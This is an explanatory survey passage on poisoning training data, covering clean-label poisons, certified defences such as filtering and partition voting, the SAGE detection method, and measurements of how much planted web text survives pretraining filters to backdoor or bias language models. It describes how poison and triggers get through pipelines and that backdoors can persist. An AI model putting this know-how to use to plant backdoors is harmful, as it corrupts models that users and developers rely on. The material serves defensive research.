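A poison sample is clean-label if it carries the label that a person would give it after looking at it. In the usual construction, the attacker takes a genuine image $x_b$ with the correct label $y_b$ and adds a change $\delta$ that is limited at every pixel $i$:

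$$x_p=x_b+\delta,\qquad |\delta_i|\le r\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad y_p=y_b .$$

To pass inspection, a poisoned image must keep its original label and be changed so little that the label remains true. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a cat among the feature collision images that still had its label but was unrecognisable, so nobody could have confirmed the label by looking.

The term "clean-label" describes the poisoned samples, not the attacker's goal. Gradient matching is a targeted attack that uses clean-label poisons. A backdoor attack is also clean-label if the trigger appears only on training images that already belong to the class the attacker wants. The term doesn't strictly apply to pretraining text, which has no labels.

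According to *SAGE*, Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators inspect data from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86 per cent of the poison samples that had altered features and correct labels, a result close to guessing. Verifying that images are clean takes slow expert work on each one.

### Limiting where poison can lie

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied how much harm an attacker can do with poison that passes a filter. The filter removes every example outside a region $\mathcal F$, called the feasible set, so poison can have an effect only if it lies inside. One simple filter keeps the points within a certain distance of their class average. Another, the slab filter, measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages.

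This restriction puts a ceiling on the damage. Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss on the clean data, $\epsilon$ the ratio of poison samples to clean examples, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that the victim ends up with. Then

$$L_c(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\Big[L_c(\theta)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(x,y,\theta)\Big].$$

Suya and colleagues later used the same argument to derive their limit, comparing the poisoned classifier's total loss with the clean classifier's. The argument also holds for any other fixed $\theta$, so the owner can use the one that gives the lowest ceiling.

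In an invented example, a linear classifier has a clean loss of 0.02 and the attacker may add 3 poison samples per 100 clean examples. If the worst loss in the feasible set is 40, the ceiling is $0.02+0.03\times40=1.22$. That ceiling is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If a filter shrinks that set until the worst loss is 4, the ceiling falls to 0.14, so the poisoned classifier misclassifies at most 14 per cent of the clean training examples. The filter helps in the same way as the feature bounds in the least-squares example.

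The ceiling applies to the clean training data, and it extends to new inputs only if the training set is large enough. It also assumes that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter and that the region is fixed in advance, though most filters have to work out the region from the data they are cleaning. The argument fails for neural networks because gradient descent may not find the parameters with the lowest total loss.

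Later work found that common filters are not enough to stop attackers who plan for them, so a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

### Guarantees from voting

Another kind of defence doesn't try to find the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi split the training set into many separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding a new example doesn't move the others.

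Suppose 1,000 such models vote on a photograph and "dog" beats "parrot" by 620 to 380. Each added poison sample falls into one part, so it can change at most one vote. A vote that switches from dog to parrot cuts the lead of 240 by two. After 119 switches dog still wins, by 501 to 499, and the 120th could produce a tie. In general, $m$ added samples can't change the answer if the lead is greater than $2m$. To be safe against 250 added samples, the owner needs a lead of more than 500, such as 751 to 249.

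The guarantee holds however the attacker made her samples, and whether or not their labels are correct. The owner doesn't need clean data to count the votes. If models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 620 to 380, then removing up to 119 added samples wouldn't have changed the result. An altered example counts twice against this limit, because it can move from one part of the data to another. The guarantee covers only the poison's effect, so an answer that would have been wrong without any poison will still be wrong.

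For a large language model, this defence requires either much weaker models or far more text and computation. The largest model of Souly and colleagues has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text into 1,000 parts gives 260 million tokens per part, which suits a model with 13 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 1,000 small models takes less computation than training the large one, but a vote among such weak models is unlikely to match it. If the developer wants every voter to be as good as the original, she needs 1,000 times as much text and computation, and then has to run 1,000 large models to produce each token.

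She could split only the fine-tuning data, which would take far less compute. But all the voting models would then start from the same pretrained model, so any poison in the pretraining text would carry over to all of them. The models also vote on one token at a time, so a guarantee for a longer answer, such as a whole paragraph, requires a large enough lead in the vote at every token.

### Certificates that cover the trigger

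A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data guarantees that poison in the training data hasn't changed the answer to a given input. But in a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers both changes. It describes the attacker by four limits: how many training examples she alters, how far she can move the features of each, how far she can change its label, and how far she can change the input when the model is in use. A certificate for an input guarantees the same answer under every attack within all four limits.

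Their defence is a form of randomized smoothing. The owner draws a random subset of the training data, adds random noise to the features and labels, trains a model, and adds noise to the input before asking for a prediction. She repeats this many times and takes the class with the highest average vote. The attack can change the vote only as far as it changes the random datasets and inputs that this procedure produces, and the certificate needs an upper limit on that change. Rose and Oprea measure it with an $f$-divergence,

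$$D_f(\nu'\,\|\,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right],$$

where $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are the probability distributions without and with the attack, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$.

The simplest choice, $f(t)=|t-1|/2$, gives a result that one can check by hand. Suppose the training set has 50,000 examples, the owner draws 500 at random for each model, with replacement, and the attacker has altered 10. The chance that a draw contains at least one altered example is

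$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{50{,}000}\right)^{500}\approx 0.095 .$$

The attack can therefore move at most 9.5 points from the leading class to the runner-up, so any lead above 19 points is safe. With 50 altered examples, the same calculation requires a lead of about 79 points. Adding noise improves this guarantee if the attacker can make only small changes, because a slightly altered image is hard to tell from the original when both have noise added. Changes to the input, such as a trigger, also reduce the lead.

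The main advance is generality. Earlier certificates needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attacker, whereas Rose and Oprea derive a limit for each component and combine the limits by fixed rules. Several earlier certificates are special cases of this framework. However, the framework is for classifiers, and it assumes that the attacker can alter examples but not insert or delete them, so its certificates don't cover someone who plants new documents on the web. The owner also has to train enough models to estimate the average vote reliably, which again requires a lot of computation.

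### Cleaning data from a few confirmed poisons

Certificates assume that the owner does not know which samples are poisoned, but many practical defences assume that she has a set of examples known to be clean and compare everything else with it. *SAGE* reports that Zeng and colleagues tested five such defences and found that their performance collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100.

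*SAGE* starts from a much smaller set that contains both kinds of examples. In the main CIFAR-10 test an expert has confirmed 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different collection of photographs turns every image into a list of features. For each remaining image $i$ the program then computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

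where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and confirmed image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The number $\tau$ determines how strongly the most similar images dominate. The program removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least one half.

An image that resembles all 22 images equally scores 2/22, or about 0.09. To score one half, it has to resemble the two poisoned images so closely that each weighs as much as ten average clean ones. The formula has no parameters fitted to the 22 images, so the method can't overfit them as an ordinary classifier would.

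The table shows results against the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poison samples and pixel changes of at most 16. The three rival defences are Deep k-NN, which removes images whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label; Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset; and EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

| Defence | Poison samples found | Images removed | Attack success, % | Accuracy, % |
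|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 95 | 94.9 |
| *SAGE* | 480 | 897 | 5 | 89.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10 | 90.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40 | 89.5 |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5 | 87.9 |

The new method found nearly all the poison and discarded few clean images, and it did about as well against two other targeted attacks. But the last two columns are puzzling, because Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 poison samples, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell by about seven points under EPIC and about five under each of the others, even though Deep k-NN removed less than half a per cent of the data. The defended networks may have trained differently from the undefended one, which could explain part of the drop in attack success. The number of poison samples found is therefore better evidence for the method than the success rate.

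Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. The method cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91 to 13 per cent, but three other backdoors still succeeded in 27 to 46 per cent of cases. A competing method, FLARE, reduced those three success rates to between 7 and 10 per cent, but the resulting network was about 50 per cent accurate.

On Tiny-ImageNet, *SAGE* found only 126 of 250 poison samples. The attack's success rate still fell from 30 to 10 per cent, but that was a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials. The choice of clean examples also mattered a lot. When the 20 clean images on CIFAR-10 were drawn at random instead of two from each class, *SAGE* discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

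The owner needs two confirmed poison samples to begin, so the method suits investigating a known attack rather than finding out whether one has happened. The tests also used only attacks that predate the defence, so none of the seven was designed to evade it.

### How much planted text survives

All these defences come from work on labelled datasets of modest size. Web corpora are far larger, and an attacker must first be able to get data into them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an outsider could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images, a large number for any attack that needs a fixed count of poison samples.

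Poison placed in source material may never reach the model, because developers discard much of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poison is lost this way. They used stored copies of web pages, so nothing went onto a live site, and replaced real reader comments with poison in the form of short questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the public software behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Each percentage in the table is a share of what reached that stage.

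| Stage | Share that survives, % |
|---|---:|
| Extraction of plain text from the page | 71.9 |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8 |
| English-language filter | 40.4 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1 |
| All four stages | about 4 |

About one planted comment in 25 would have ended up in the training data. As a share of all crawled pages, including those without comments, the figure is 0.13 per cent, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent. Graf and colleagues point out that this exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl.

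The filters hardly reacted to the poison, despite the 96 per cent loss. After extraction, 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2 per cent of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters evaluate whole documents, and a few dozen words seldom change the outcome, so most pages are removed with or without the poison. An attacker can compensate by planting more comments, but has little to gain from writing better ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds with feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly.

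They also combine their survival rates with the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, and conclude that enough poison could get through to plant a backdoor. This conclusion is less certain than the survival rates, because the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of 37 words contain fewer than 10,000 words in total. Nobody has shown that so little text, surrounded by ordinary pages, would install the same backdoor.

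Some kinds of planted text are much less likely to survive than others. Advertisements supplied by outside networks left no text in the training data, because the crawler saves a page before they load. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, and Graf and colleagues tested what this does to poison that has passed the filters. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65 per cent of the documents. Harmful answers survived in 70 per cent, but the trigger meant to activate them survived in only 7 per cent. Random characters meant to produce gibberish survived in about 1 per cent. Rewriting text for quality therefore removes most backdoors that depend on an odd string, even if the developer isn't looking for them.

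Poisoned data that survives filtering can still influence a model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the tokens favoured one company over a competitor. The largest model preferred the favoured company 11 to 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced this gap to 2 to 3 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models.

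These numbers come from one crawl and one filtering pipeline. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and don't publish their filters, so survival rates in their pipelines could be higher or lower.

### Open edits and open sabotage

Some people who influence training data are not attackers. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, openly and within the site's rules. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied whether 125 of the volunteers' edits, on 115 pages, affect language models.

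In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They then differentiated through the whole fine-tuning run, much as the metagradient attack does, to estimate how much each passage had helped the model predict certain questions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages were all edits by the group in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and politicians, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance. Fine-tuning on the edits also lowered the model's perplexity on animal welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4.

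The result is narrower than the paper's claim that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. Half of the fine-tuning passages were edits and the other half were unrelated to animals, so the experiment mostly confirms that a model learns about animal welfare from text about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they need a comparison with other texts on the same subject, and that they measured prediction rather than what a chatbot tells its users.

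For the largest models, the researchers rely on an estimate that the edits' influence is only two to five times weaker than in small models, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other sources repeat the same facts. But this estimate compares the pretraining corpora of small and large models, whereas in the experiment the edits made up half of a set of 236 passages. They would be diluted far more in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The researchers disclose that they belong to animal welfare organisations, and one of them belongs to the group that made the edits.

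No filter should remove such edits, since they are accurate and Wikipedia's editors have accepted them. Inspection can show whether a text is false, badly written or out of place, but not whether its author hoped to influence a model. It is doubtful that this motive should count against a true statement.

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers, reportedly computer code with deliberate errors. Its organizers openly aim to inflict "damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) quotes in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. He gives no measured effect, and writes that it remains to be seen how many sites will take part and how easily companies can filter the material out. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*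 described a wider movement with similar aims, also without any measurement.

There is some reason to expect the campaign to have little effect. It is meant to cause general damage, and in the experiments of Halder and colleagues, such damage depended on the poison's share of the training text. The bad code would therefore have to make up a noticeable fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and the more uniform it is, the easier it should be to recognise. The campaign's organisers have also announced it, so developers know to look for it.

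### Moving second in a very large corpus

The attacker has to act first, because she can't revise a document once the developer has copied it. In Lu and colleagues' game, the attacker leads and the victim follows by training on whatever data arrives, but a real developer can choose her defences after the poison is in place. The developer can strip out reader comments before extracting the text, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat new passages with suspicion, as Graf and colleagues suggest. She can also rewrite the text, test the finished model and, if she finds something, search the corpus for its source and train again.

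This advantage is worth most to a developer who knows what to look for, which is harder to learn from a large corpus. The largest model in the pretraining experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Suppose that 250 of these documents were poisoned and that a filter for web text worked as well as *SAGE* did on CIFAR-10, where it found about 96 per cent of the poison and wrongly removed up to 1 per cent of the clean images. The filter would remove 240 poisoned documents and up to about 1.5 million clean ones. As few as one in 6,500 of the removed documents would be poisoned, compared with usually at least half of the removed images on CIFAR-10, so a person reading through them would be unlikely to confirm the attack.

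The developer wouldn't need to confirm it, because losing 1 per cent of the corpus does little harm and the ten poisoned documents left over are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. A good automatic filter could therefore protect a corpus that is too large for people to inspect. But nobody has shown a filter that good for web text, and existing filters remove poisoned pages at nearly the same rate as clean ones.

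A larger dataset does protect against general damage, which depends on the poison's share of the data. But the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the dataset. This fits a warning that Nolan (2025) quotes in *Fortune*, that defenders should stop assuming dataset size alone is enough to protect them. The same speaker mentions preliminary evidence that further training on curated, clean data helps weaken what the poison introduced.

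TechRadar suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more attractive targets than large chatbots, because their datasets are narrower and go through fewer checks. But narrow datasets are also more practical for people to read. At half a minute each, one person could read 10,000 fine-tuning examples in about 83 hours, but would need more than 600 working years to read the 155 million documents in the pretraining corpus.
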